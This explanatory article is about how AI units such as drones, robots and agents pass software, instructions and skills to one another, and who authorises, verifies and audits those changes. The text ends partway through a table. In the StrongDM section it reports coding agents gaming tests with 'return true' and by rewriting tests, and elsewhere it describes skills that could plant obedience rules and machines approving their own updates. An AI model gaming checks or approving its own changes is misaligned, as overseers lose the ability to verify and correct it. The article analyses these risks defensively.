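# Software updates that AI units send to other AI units: who may authorise them, how they are verified, and how they are audited

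## What it means for one AI unit to update another

A peer update is a change to one AI unit's software that comes from another unit instead of from the engineers who maintain it. A unit is a single AI system that is in service and acts on its own. It can be a robot, a drone or a software agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A fleet is a group of units that run the same or related software under one operator or on one network. Engineers have long sent updates to fleets from a central release system, which controlled who could approve a change and kept a record of it. When units pass changes to each other, and sometimes write them, someone has to decide again who can approve a change and how to record it.

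Two American companies, Collins Aerospace and Parasanti, a startup that makes software for military devices, made an early attempt at this. Collins's parent company, RTX (2024), announced that drones "teach" each other behaviours in mid-mission "without the need for human intervention". RTX's *In the middle of a mission, these UAVs learned new tricks* (2024) gives a fuller account. A helicopter releases a team of drones. Crewed aircraft then receive intelligence that calls for a different approach, and the team needs other software to finish the job. An additional drone flies out to the team and installs that software within seconds, which saves the team a trip back to the helicopter. A Collins programme manager gave a commercial reason for doing this, which is that drones can be smaller and cheaper if they don't have to carry every program from the start.

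The companies ran the demonstration as a simulated scenario in a Collins laboratory in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and RTX wrote that they were still working toward flight tests. The trade-press article *Drones Swarm Gets Software Upgraded in Mid-flight by UAV* (2024) leaves out the word "simulated", so it reads like a report of a real flight. The demonstration is evidence that the two companies' products work together and that Collins wants to offer the capability, but it does not show how such a transfer would go over a contested radio link.

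In its accounts, RTX reports that the additional drone carried the software using a Parasanti application called UNITE, but does not name who wrote the software or who approved its installation. Engineers probably wrote it beforehand, since the drone delivered a finished package and neither account describes a drone writing code. The phrase about human intervention fits a person having approved the package weeks earlier, and it fits equally well a design in which nobody approved anything. It is also unclear who or what decided to send the additional drone, because RTX credits the decision to Parasanti's application and the trade-press article credits it to "the team".

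Not every update that a drone receives in flight is a peer update. Lockheed Martin (2022) described a demonstration in which a Stalker surveillance drone detected a simulated military target and project engineers then changed the drone's software while it flew. Lockheed Martin's *Teaming Up to Accelerate Autonomy of Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* describes later work on swarms of small quadcopters, which aims to let drones receive new software modules "on-the-fly". The receiving drone may go through the same steps whether the package comes from an engineer or from another drone, but the two cases differ in who is responsible for the package.

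### Program code, instructions and weights

Behavioural code is anything a unit can install that changes what it does. Program code is the familiar kind. Suppose a delivery robot runs the line `if distance < 5.0: stop()` and an update changes the 5.0 to 2.0. The robot now lets people come within two metres before it halts. An engineer who compares the two versions can easily see the change and test it.

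Written instructions serve a similar purpose in agents built on language models. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its standing instructions in ordinary text files. According to *Agents Unleashed*, one file, SOUL.md, holds the rules for the agent's behaviour, and another, HEARTBEAT.md, sets when and how the agent connects to other applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files. If SOUL.md contains the sentence "Ask me before you write to a stranger" and somebody adds "unless another agent has vouched for them", anyone can read the new sentence, but it is much harder to predict how the agent will act on it, because a language model has to interpret "vouched for" afresh each time.

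Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. OpenClaw's users can install skills from a public directory, and robots have begun to use skills too. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, coding agents write programs for robots, run them, work out why they failed and repair them. Repairs that pass a test run go into a shared library for later tasks. 量子位's *具身智能的Skill时刻！英伟达开源机器人技能库，Jim Fan：范式变了*, a Chinese news article about the system, describes a robot that could see a radio but never got near it. The agent found that the route planner kept choosing destinations too close to obstacles. It wrote down a general lesson that when planning fails in this way, the robot should try approaching from 45, 90 or 180 degrees until one path is clear. That lesson now applies to microwave ovens and furniture as well as radios.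 The lesson is text, but it is meant to change the programs that a model writes next, so there is no sharp border between instructions and program code.

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output for a given input. A large model has billions of them. Training slightly changes many of them at once, for example one from 0.0131 to 0.0129 and another from −0.4420 to −0.4417. No single weight corresponds to a rule that a reviewer could read, so a reviewer can find every difference between two sets of weights without learning what the robot will now do differently.

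*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives a recent example with up to 96 robots. Human experts first trained a shared policy, the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The training system took its examples from the successful attempts and used the failures to decide which ones to emphasise. It compared up to three seconds of recording from shortly before a failure with the successful attempts, found similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the robots had done there. On a phone-packaging task, two robots that had contributed no training data went from 95 to 118 successes in 120 trials (79.2% to 98.3%).

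A central system computed the weights in that experiment, and the policy ran on cloud computers that the robots queried, so no robot sent weights to another. The case still belongs with peer updates in terms of authorship, because the behaviour that spread through the fleet came from the robots' own recorded actions and no engineer wrote it.

### Author, carrier and authoriser

Naming the roles separately clears up the confusion over the Cedar Rapids demonstration. The author writes the update, the carrier delivers it, and the authoriser is the party whose approval makes it valid. This separation predates AI fleets. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes it for connected devices such as sensors and appliances. The paper is an informational document, not a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops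 the internet's technical standards. In its design, the author cannot start an update. The author passes the new software to the device operator, who runs the fleet from day to day, and the software may pass through other parties before it reaches the authorising party.

They also describe a "trust provisioning authority", usually the manufacturer, which tells each device in advance whose approval counts and for what. So even in a fleet where machines approve updates, somebody or something gave them that power.

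Moran and colleagues leave open how an update package is carried. It can travel by USB stick, Bluetooth, or a mesh network in which devices relay data to one another, because two pieces of cryptography protect the package itself rather than the connection.

A hash function $H$ turns a file $m$ of any length into a short string $H(m)$ that serves as its fingerprint. If one character of the file changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A signature ties the fingerprint to a key:

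- The authoriser holds a private key $sk$, which stays secret, and gives every unit the matching public key $pk$.
- To approve $m$, the authoriser computes $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(m))$ and sends $s$ along with the file.
- A unit that receives some file $m'$ computes $H(m')$ for itself and runs $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(m'), s)$. The check succeeds only if $m'$ is the file that the authoriser signed.

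The unit must already hold the public key, obtained by some route other than the update, because a forger could otherwise send a false key with a false package. A short accompanying file, the manifest, names the devices the update is for and gives it a sequence number. The number lets the unit reject an older version, which an attacker might send because it has a known flaw and its signature is still valid.

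RTX considers it an advantage for a drone to deliver software at close range, because an adversary has less chance to intercept the transfer. This protects secrecy, which Moran and colleagues treat as optional. They do require authentication, which would stop the team from accepting software from a hostile drone. RTX mentions no signature check in either account.

A signature shows only that the holder of the key approved those exact bytes. It doesn't show that the holder read them or that the software is good. The holder may not be a person either, since a key works equally well in a machine's memory. The risk therefore changes as a peer takes on more of the roles.

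| Roles the peer holds | Example | What the receiving units rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A drone brings a package that engineers wrote and signed | The engineers' signature. The drone can lose or delay the package, but cannot alter it unnoticed |
| Carrier and author | A robot writes a repair and sends it on; a person or a separate machine approves it | The approver's ability to judge code that no engineer wrote |
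| Carrier, author and authoriser | A robot writes a repair, signs it with a key that the others accept, and sends it on | The robot itself. If it is faulty or an attacker controls it, no other party stands in the way |

Real systems do not always fit one row. In ASPIRE, a coding agent writes the repair, a test run shows whether it works, and a central coordinator manages the library. Machines fill every role, but no single machine fills them all. How much safety this division adds depends on whether the author and the approver make different mistakes. If the same language model writes and judges the repair, it may well miss the same flaw twice.

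Either the sender or the receiver can also start delivery. In a push, the sender decides when to send an update and which units receive it. In a pull, the receiving unit checks a source for updates, as agents do when they fetch instructions on a timer. Moran and colleagues favour push where speed matters, though it works only if the sender can reach the device. They also describe a hybrid in which the sender announces an update and the device then collects it. The Cedar Rapids scenario looks like a push. With push, any unit that has the right to send needs watching, and with pull, whoever controls the source does.

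### Authentication, authorisation, verification and audit

Moran and colleagues call an update "authorized remote code execution". Without authorization, remote code execution is a break-in. Four separate checks distinguish the two, and an update can pass some and fail others.

Suppose a contractor who maintains the cameras in a warehouse with forty robots uses a genuine signing key to sign a change to the robots' braking. Authentication establishes who sent or signed the update, and it succeeds because the signature really is the contractor's. The update should still fail authorisation, which checks whether that party may approve this kind of change. Moran and colleagues separate the two because parties that sign updates do not all have the same permissions, so the device has to check the signer's permissions as well as its identity.

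If the chief engineer, who has every permission, signs a braking change that contains a mistake, both of those checks succeed and the robots brake late. Verification should catch the mistake. It includes checking authenticity, but the harder part is establishing, before installation, that the update does what its author claims. ASPIRE uses a test run for this. For ordinary devices, much of this testing happens before release, which is outside the protocol that Moran and colleagues describe. The device itself can confirm that the software is intact, current and meant for its model, and it can keep the previous version in case the new one fails to start, but these measures don't establish that the brakes work.

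If the corrected version reaches only 28 of the 40 robots before the network fails, an audit afterwards must establish which 28 have it and what the other 12 are running. In the design of Moran and colleagues, a status tracker gives the operator this information, along with diagnostic data when an installation goes wrong. That was enough for fleets whose software had a known author. When an update began as one robot's repair and passed through several others, an investigator also needs its provenance: which unit produced it, from what experience, and who or what approved it.

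### Four positions on who may authorise

People disagree about approval, not automatic installation. Moran and colleagues already expected connected devices to update themselves without any action by the user, and considered this the only practical way to fix flaws in large numbers of devices. There are four main positions on approval.

- A person signs every update before any unit installs it, no matter who wrote or carried it.
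- Machines approve updates on their own, within limits that people set in advance.
- The fleet decides by agreement, so that a unit installs an update once enough other units have endorsed it.
- Units have no means of changing one another, and every change comes through the engineers' release system.

Each rule would change what happens over Cedar Rapids. Under the first, the extra drone may still fly out, but only with a package that a person has signed. That is easy if the engineers prepared the package before the mission, and much harder if the need arises during it. Under the second, the team might accept new sensor software from the extra drone at once but refuse anything that affects navigation. Under the third, the team's drones would compare their own checks of the package before any of them ran it, so they would need working radio contact with one another. Under the fourth, the team's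 drones would fly back to the helicopter.

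## The case for a person's signature on every update

Supporters of a mandatory signature want a named person to approve each update before any unit installs it, and to answer for what it does afterwards. A unit may write an update or carry it to its peers, as when a drone flies new software out to its team, but it may never approve one. The argument is partly about judgement and partly about responsibility. A robot cannot lose its licence or pay damages, so if a robot approves a faulty braking change, the operator has to look for a responsible person after the accident, and may find several who each assumed that somebody else had checked.

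### Who already works this way

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, requires a person to sign every proposed change. The contributor ends the change with a line that reads "Signed-off-by", followed by a name. This line certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that the contributor has the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding the line on the grounds that only humans can legally make this certification. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing, add the line personally and take full responsibility.

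The assistant may still find a bug, reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and describe it. It must also state what it could not build or test, because kernel maintainers already lose too much time to unverified reports. It then leaves the result with a person, who alone can authorise it, since the assistant "must never send anything itself".

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where the developer Sasha Levin pressed for a written consensus. The resulting document, released with Linux 7.0, asks contributors to mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. Levin promised to write the rule down but not to enforce it. Enforcement would be difficult because the sign-off is plain text with no cryptographic protection, so a contributor could let an agent type it and nobody would notice. The sign-off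 also certifies only the right to submit the code, not that the code works.

Amazon is a more doubtful example, because it says reports that it introduced new approval requirements are false. Its shopping site had four serious incidents within a week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell had also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

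Amazon has confirmed that after an interruption at AWS, its cloud business, it made a colleague's review mandatory before an engineer can access live systems. This is firmer evidence than the disputed email, although the rule concerns access in general and not AI-written changes in particular.

Amazon's explanation of the one AI-related incident on its shopping site also shows a limit of human approval. An engineer was in charge of the change but followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A second approver would have helped only by checking that advice against a source other than the same tool.

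Vehicle regulators make a company responsible for software updates. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), came into force in January 2021 and sets conditions on software updates for vehicle approval. According to the software firm itemis's glossary, a manufacturer needs an audited system for managing software updates to get a vehicle type approved for sale. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to each identification number, and must assess whether each update affects the existing approval. These duties apply to updates delivered by cable in a workshop as well as by radio.

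In an example from the certification firm UL, a manufacturer's identifier for steering software would begin with RX79, after the UN regulation on steering. If an update fails, the manufacturer has to be able to restore the previous state. So if one car sent new steering software to another, the manufacturer would still have to account for the version and decide whether it needed new approval. This makes a company and its procedures responsible for every update, but it does not require a named person to answer for each one.

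### How a peer can carry code that it cannot alter

The position depends on carriers being unable to tamper with the updates they carry. Engineers worked on this problem two decades ago for wireless sensor networks, in which many small battery-powered devices, called nodes, are spread over a field or a building. Most nodes are out of range of the base station, so new software has to travel from node to node.

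*Seluge* (Hyun, Ning and colleagues, 2007) describes Deluge, which was a widely used protocol for passing programs from node to node across a network. Deluge divides a program into pages. Each node periodically announces which version it has and how many pages of it. A neighbour that lacks the next page requests it, then offers it to others once the page is complete. A node requests a page only when it has all the earlier ones. Since nodes pass pages on before they have the whole program, different pages can move through different parts of the network at once.

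The Deluge protocol did not check where a program came from. Krontiris and Dimitriou, in *Authenticated In-Network Programming for Wireless Sensor Networks*, warn that an attacker could spread malicious code through such protocols and take control of the network. A node can check an ordinary signature over the whole program only after the last page arrives, and by then it has passed on all the others. Checking a signature on every page would take too much computation and drain the node's small battery. Hyun and colleagues put one signature check at about 2.43 seconds on a MicaZ, a common sensor device of the period, so a 40-page program would need about 97 seconds of computation on every node.

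Two groups independently found a way to manage with one signature. Lanigan and colleagues (2006), in *Sluice*, link the pages of a program in a chain of hashes. Dutta, Hui and colleagues (2006), in *Securing the Deluge network programming system*, build the same kind of chain from individual messages, which are smaller than pages. The page version is easier to follow. The base station divides the program into pages $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and computes the hashes backwards, from the last page to the first:

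$$h_n = H(P_n), \qquad h_i = H(P_i, h_{i+1}) \quad \text{for } i = n-1, \dots, 1$$

It signs only $h_1$, and it sends each page $P_i$ together with the next hash, $h_{i+1}$. With a program of three pages, a node does the following:

1. It receives $h_1$ with the signature and checks the signature against the base station's public key. It will not need to check another.
2. It receives $P_1$ and $h_2$, computes $H(P_1, h_2)$ and compares the result with $h_1$. If they match, the page and $h_2$ are both genuine, and the node can offer the page to its neighbours.
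3. It receives $P_2$ and $h_3$ and compares $H(P_2, h_3)$ with $h_2$, which it now trusts.
4. It receives $P_3$ and compares $H(P_3)$ with $h_3$.

Suppose an attacker has captured a neighbouring node and changes one instruction in $P_2$. The page no longer matches $h_2$, so the receiving node discards it without forwarding it and requests the page again from another node. Replacing $h_3$ so that a false third page would match also fails, because $h_2$ covers $h_3$ as well. To get a false page accepted, the attacker would have to steal the base station's private key or break the hash function.

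A hostile carrier can still obstruct an update. In the page version, a node cannot check any of a page's many packets until it has the whole page. Hyun and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore fill the node's memory with junk packets and crowd out the real ones. The message version shortens the wait, but a node can check a message only after the one before it. Dutta and colleagues have the node store messages that arrive early, so junk can take up its memory again. If the node discards early messages instead, losing one packet means resending all the later packets of that page.

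*Seluge* places the hash of each packet in the matching packet of the previous page. For example, packet 7 of page 4 contains the hash of packet 7 of page 5. A node that has completed page 4 can then check each packet of page 5 as it arrives, in any order.

Hyun and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls some of the nodes, but they assume that nobody can compromise the base station. That assumption matters for a fleet of robots because a hash chain lets the operator send updates through units it does not trust, but makes the safety of the whole fleet depend on one private key.

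### Dividing the approval among several keys

The Update Framework, an open design for software update systems, is built on the expectation that someone will eventually steal a key. If a system uses a single key, the thief can compromise every device that trusts that key. The design therefore splits the signing among four required roles, set out in the framework's *Roles and metadata*, and each role signs its own small file of facts about the software.

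- **Root** lists the keys that belong to each role, and how many of them must sign.
- **Targets** lists the approved update files, with a hash for each.
- **Snapshot** records which versions of the lists belong together, so that a unit cannot receive an old list mixed with a new one.
- **Timestamp** states which snapshot is the latest. It expires quickly, so a unit notices if someone is withholding news from it.

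A unit starts with the timestamp, which leads it to the snapshot, then to the targets list and finally to the update. It installs the update only if every signature along the way is valid.

| Stolen key | What a thief can do with it | What the thief still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Keep assuring units that nothing new has come out, so that they miss a repair | Approve any file |
| Snapshot | Nothing alone. With the timestamp key as well, offer units an inconsistent set of genuine lists | Approve any file |
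| Targets | Sign a list that contains a malicious file | Get units to accept the list, unless the thief also has the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Root, in the required number | Replace the keys of every other role, and then send anything | Nothing remains out of reach |

A thief also needs a way to reach the units, such as control of the download server. In a fleet where units send updates to each other, a captured unit already provides one.

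The targets row may look surprising, since that role approves the software. Linux Pro Magazine's *Software updates and TUF* explains that a thief with only the targets key can sign files but cannot change the separate metadata that tells a unit to install them. This protection works only if the operator keeps the keys apart. An early specification in the code repository of Nmap, a network-scanning tool, advises storing the root key offline and ensuring that no single failure exposes both the targets key and the snapshot key (which it calls the release key). The timestamp key can stay on a connected machine, because that role must sign often and cannot approve software.

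A role can also have several keys and a signature threshold. If root has five keys and requires three signatures, a thief needs three keys, and the operator can lose two and still carry on. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} (0.05)^k (0.95)^{5-k} \approx 0.0012$$

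or about 0.12%, against 5% for a single key. The gain depends on the word "independently". If all five people keep their keys on the same model of laptop, and the laptop has a flaw, one attack may take all five.

The Update Framework does not require the signers to be people. *Linux Pro Magazine* mentions that an operator can set up a server to sign uploaded files automatically. The units would receive valid signatures and could not tell whether a person or a server had made them. Those who want a person's signature on every update would therefore add a rule that people keep the root and targets keys and machines get at most the snapshot and timestamp keys.

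### Computers that update one another inside a car

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to vehicles. A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the brakes, windows and engine, and most have no connection outside the car. One computer, the primary, downloads the updates and passes them to the others, the secondaries, much as one unit in a small fleet might carry software for its peers.

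The manufacturer runs two sources of signed metadata. The image repository lists all the software that the manufacturer has approved, and its keys can stay offline because the list changes only with a new release. The director repository gives instructions to individual cars, such as "install version 12 on the brake computer". It has to answer many cars quickly, so its keys stay on connected machines, where they are easier to steal.

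A computer that performs full verification checks the metadata from both sources. It installs an update only if the director's instruction refers to software on the image repository's list. Someone who steals the director's keys could send a car genuine but unsuitable software, but could not add anything to the list. The primary always performs full verification.

Some secondaries have too little memory or computing power for full verification. They perform partial verification, checking only the director's signature on the list of targets and whether the update matches that list. They rely on the primary for everything else. An attacker who has only the director's keys would still fail, because the primary would reject the false software. If the attacker also controls the primary, a secondary that performs partial verification will install false software that full verification would have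 rejected.

The same weakness can appear in any fleet with units of unequal power. If a larger drone checks updates for a smaller one, it takes on part of the authoriser's role, even if the written policy reserves approval for people. Uptane defines a role as a party, "human or machine", that controls keys and signs one type of metadata, so it leaves the manufacturer to decide whether a person must approve updates.

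### Why instructions need the same gate

All of these methods work on any kind of file, including written instructions, which can change a unit as much as program code can. For example, xAI gives its chatbot Grok a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. In February 2025, users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. The company reversed it after users pointed it out.

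On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

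Both explanations come from the company, and neither told the public who was accountable for the change. Even so, they show how much a few sentences can change Grok's behaviour without anyone touching its program code or weights. The May incident also shows the difference between requiring people to review changes and having servers reject unreviewed ones. If the servers running Grok had accepted a prompt only with a reviewer's signature, the author of the May change would have needed a reviewer's key as well as access to the file.

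Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a gate of this kind for skills, the packages of instructions that agents load. Metere treats a skill as three things together:

$$\text{Skill} = (M, \text{content}, \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a signature over the other two parts, and $M$ is a manifest that declares what the skill may do, such as read one folder and send messages to one channel. The manifest also names the signer and gives the version and a verification level. The software that runs the agent loads the skill only after confirming that it knows the signer, that the signature is valid, and that this signer has the right to claim that level.

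The level determines how often the agent has to ask before it does something irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment.

- **Unverified** is the default, even for a skill with a valid signature. Every irreversible action needs approval.
- **Declared** means that an authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the manifest. The agent may perform the declared actions without asking a person, but it needs approval for anything else.
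- **Tested** means that the skill has also passed a trial among agents with instructions to behave destructively.
- **Formal** would require a proof that a machine can check. Metere calls this level aspirational.

The trial compares a list of the changes actually made to a set of files with a list of the changes that the log records as approved and carried out. A skill passes if the two lists match entry for entry. Metere tried this check in 27,000 simulated runs, 5,400 of them clean and the rest with a planted fault. It raised no false alarms and missed no faults. The planted faults were of the four kinds that the comparison catches by definition, so the result mostly confirms that the program works as designed.

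The comparison checks which file changed and how, but not what the agent wrote there. If a skill has permission to edit SOUL.md, the file that holds an agent's rules of behaviour, it could add "obey any agent that asks politely" and still pass. Metere acknowledges this gap. Metere works for Enclawed, which shares its name with the software the paper presents as a working example, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

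Metere lists an agent that writes its own skills among the attackers, because a harmful skill written by mistake does the same damage as one written with bad intentions. A self-written skill therefore starts out unverified. Loaded skills cannot change once a session has begun, and an attempt to edit one counts as an irreversible action that needs approval. The log keeps the hashes of the old and new text whether or not the edit is approved. An approved edit creates a new skill, which somebody has to verify before the next session.

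Under Metere's proposal, a coding agent in Nvidia's ASPIRE could still write down its lesson about approaching a radio from other angles, but robots could not treat the lesson as trusted until someone had verified it and the system had restarted. Metere's support for human signatures is qualified, though, because an operator may delegate the testing to an automated pipeline, and a written policy may replace the person who responds to requests for approval.

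### What a signature leaves open

Critics of human sign-off object that a person's signature does not make an update safe. In 2020 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed malicious code that carried the company's genuine signature. Metere, who supports human sign-off, makes the same objection, comparing trust in a signed skill to assuming that a signed program contains no malware. A 2026 survey that Metere cites found at least one vulnerability in about 26% of skills shared by user communities.

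Supporters can accept all of this and still want the signature. It keeps out updates that nobody approved, including those from the captured sensor node and prompt changes from employees without a key. It also lets a robot confirm that it has received the exact bytes an engineer tested. Without that confirmation, even a week of testing a braking update would not protect the robot. When an approved update causes harm, the operator knows from the signature whom to ask.

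The case for a person's signature is strong when the signer can judge the update. An engineer who reads that a stopping distance has been shortened can refuse the change. If the update is a new set of model weights, the same engineer can confirm little more than having seen the test results. A company might also keep the signature just to have a name on the approval. If a reviewer gets four minutes to check 2,000 lines of code, the signature determines who takes the blame but doesn't make the robots safer.

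### Whether people can keep up

Reviewers may be heading towards spending four minutes on 2,000 lines of code. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for review, was 2.09 times the baseline. The share of requests that projects merged (accepted into the main code) stayed flat, as did the share they later reverted (took back out).

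A team that used to receive 100 requests, merge 80 and revert 2 of those would now, at the same rates, receive 209, merge about 167 and revert about 4. This could be good news, since the projects absorbed about twice as many changes and reverted no larger a share of them. But the same figures could result if reviewers had begun to approve changes with less attention and most of the resulting flaws had yet to surface. Changes are reverted only when somebody notices a problem, so the revert rate is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The time reviewers spent on each change and the number of flaws they found would be better evidence.

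Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The figure is the company's own measurement and does not cover who reviewed the code. It does show that people no longer write most of the code at one large developer. If people there are still to authorise updates, they have to approve code that they mostly did not write, and they cannot rely on remembering why each line is there.

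A fleet could make the problem worse. Suppose 200 warehouse robots each propose one repair a day and a careful reading takes 15 minutes. Reading every proposal would take 50 hours a day, which is enough work for eight or nine people reading for six hours each. Metere expects that people under such a load will approve every request without looking, and concludes that a gate on every irreversible action would then provide no real review. Metere did not measure this, but anyone who has clicked through a long series of permission windows will find it believable.

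Supporters have several ways to reduce the load. The 200 robots probably run into many of the same problems, so an engineer could combine their proposals into one weekly update and read that properly, though a robot with a known fault would then keep it for up to a week. The kernel's rules suggest another way, since an assistant that has reproduced the bug and tested its fix leaves the reviewer much less to find out. But the reviewer then depends on the assistant's account of its own tests, and that kind of dependence led the Amazon engineer to follow the wiki.

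The operator can also divide the authority. Uptane and The Update Framework both allow delegation, in which one role passes part of its signing duty to another party. A night-shift technician could hold a key that is valid only for camera settings. This helps with urgent repairs, when requiring three signatures would mean waking three people, but it does not reduce the total amount people have to read. Some operators will want a person to read only the risky updates, but then someone has to decide which ones are risky. If a machine decides, it is approving the updates that no person reads.

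Extra staff and better tools do not help a drone team that has lost radio contact. Packages that engineers signed before the mission cover only the situations they foresaw, and nobody can sign a repair that a drone writes while out of contact. If every update needs a person's signature, the other drones must carry on with the fault or turn back, even if the repair is sound.

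## The case for approval by machines within limits set in advance

A drone team that has lost radio contact could still install a repair if people had decided before take-off which changes were acceptable and which tests a change had to pass. One of the drones would run the tests and approve the repair itself. Supporters of this arrangement want people to write the rules and machines to apply them to each update.

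Supporters' main argument is that nobody can read 200 repairs a day with care, but one person could spend a month on the rules for all of them. A program would then apply those rules as strictly to the last repair of the day as to the first. Supporters can also answer the complaint that nobody is responsible any more by saying that whoever chose the limits and tests is to blame if they were too loose.

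### A company where nobody reads the code

StrongDM sells software that controls who can reach which computer systems. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives two rules for the company's AI team: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". StrongDM explains on its website that people still define what the system should do, the scenarios it has to handle and the constraints that matter. AI agents then write, test and revise the program. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, this loop runs until the program passes a set of held-back scenarios and keeps passing them.

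The team started holding scenarios back because its agents took shortcuts with ordinary tests. One shortcut was the line `return true`. In a program that decides whether a user may open a file, that line passes any test that only tries permitted users, and it lets everybody else in too. An agent could also rewrite a test that sat next to the code. So the team wrote descriptions of how a user would work with the software from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team calls the score "satisfaction":

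$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{runs that probably satisfy the user}}{\text{all observed runs}}$$

Suppose there are 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, and 960 of the 1,000 runs go well, so satisfaction is 96%. The 40 failures may be scattered across the scenarios, or they may all come from two scenarios that fail every time. If one of those two is withdrawing access from a dismissed employee, there is a serious fault that can't be seen from the average.

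The agents can do thousands of test runs an hour because they test against copies of the outside services the software depends on, such as Slack and the login service Okta. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that coding agents built the copies too, mostly from the services' public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, aimed for full compatibility with popular public software libraries for using those services, which gave the agents at least one standard they had not written themselves.

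Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, which is good evidence that the practice exists. He compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective, and is surprised that anyone would build security software this way. He also worries about the cost, because McCarthy's benchmark of at least $1,000 a day per engineer in model use comes to about $20,000 a month. Neither McCarthy nor Willison gives figures for defects or security holes, so it is unclear whether the software is as safe as software that people have reviewed.

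### Skills that change overnight

StrongDM's agents write software, but they do not update one another. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that does spread changes among agents. It works with OpenClaw and similar assistants, and it improves their shared skills in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, the system records every user's sessions with their agent, including the request, each action, each error message and the final answer. The steps in between matter because a skill often fails through something like a wrongly formatted command, which the final answer doesn't show.
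2. It groups the sessions by the skill that the agent used, and puts sessions without any skill in a group of their own. If the same skill worked for one user and failed for another, the comparison helps to show where its weakness lies.
3. A language model, the "evolver", reads the successes and failures in each group together. It then edits the skill, writes a new one or leaves things as they are. The successes tell it which parts to keep.
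4. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day's sessions, using idle users' machines. A model compares the outcomes and accepts the new version if it did better.
5. Every agent receives the accepted skills for the next day. The system keeps the rejected ones on record but does not deploy them.

The users only use their agents. A language model both writes and authorises each change, and a central store distributes it. Testing takes place overnight on a user's machine, so unapproved skills run there.

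Ma and colleagues limited the evolver by instructing it in its prompt to prefer small edits, to leave addresses and output paths alone unless the evidence clearly shows they have changed, and to skip doubtful edits. These limits hold only as long as the model follows its prompt, whereas a signature check or a file permission would hold even if it did not.

Ma and colleagues tested the system with 8 simulated users over 6 days, using tasks from WildClawBench, a set of 60 realistic assignments in six categories. They report results for four of the categories. One language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, carried out the tasks, edited the skills and validated the edits. The last column of this table comes from the researchers' log of the nightly decisions.

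| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain in points | What changed the night before each rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | A rewritten skill for summarising messages |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | A new check that input files exist (7.27 points), later no change to any skill (4.55 points) |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | A new check of the working folder |
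| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | No change to any skill |

### Whether the skills can get worse

Ma and colleagues conclude that "the deployed skill pool does not degrade over time", since the validator accepts only improvements. This does not follow, because the validator scores each skill only on a sample of tasks, and a worse skill can score higher by chance.

Suppose the old skill succeeds on 70% of tasks and the new one on 65%. Each gets 10 independent attempts, and the new skill replaces the old one if it scores higher. If $X$ is the old skill's number of successes and $Y$ the new one's, the chance of accepting the worse skill is

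$$P(Y > X) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} P(Y = k)\,P(X < k) \approx 0.315$$

The validator makes the fleet worse in 31.5% of such comparisons. In another 18.4%, the two skills tie and the existing one stays. If six candidates of this quality were each compared with the same existing skill, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 90%.

A stricter rule helps, but it also rejects good skills. The next table adds a new skill that really is better, with a success rate of 75%.

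| Rule for replacing a skill that succeeds 70% of the time | Accepts a 65% skill | Accepts a 75% skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks each, higher score wins | 31.5% | 50.1% |
| 10 tasks each, new skill must win by at least 3 | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| 100 tasks each, higher score wins | about 20% | about 76% |
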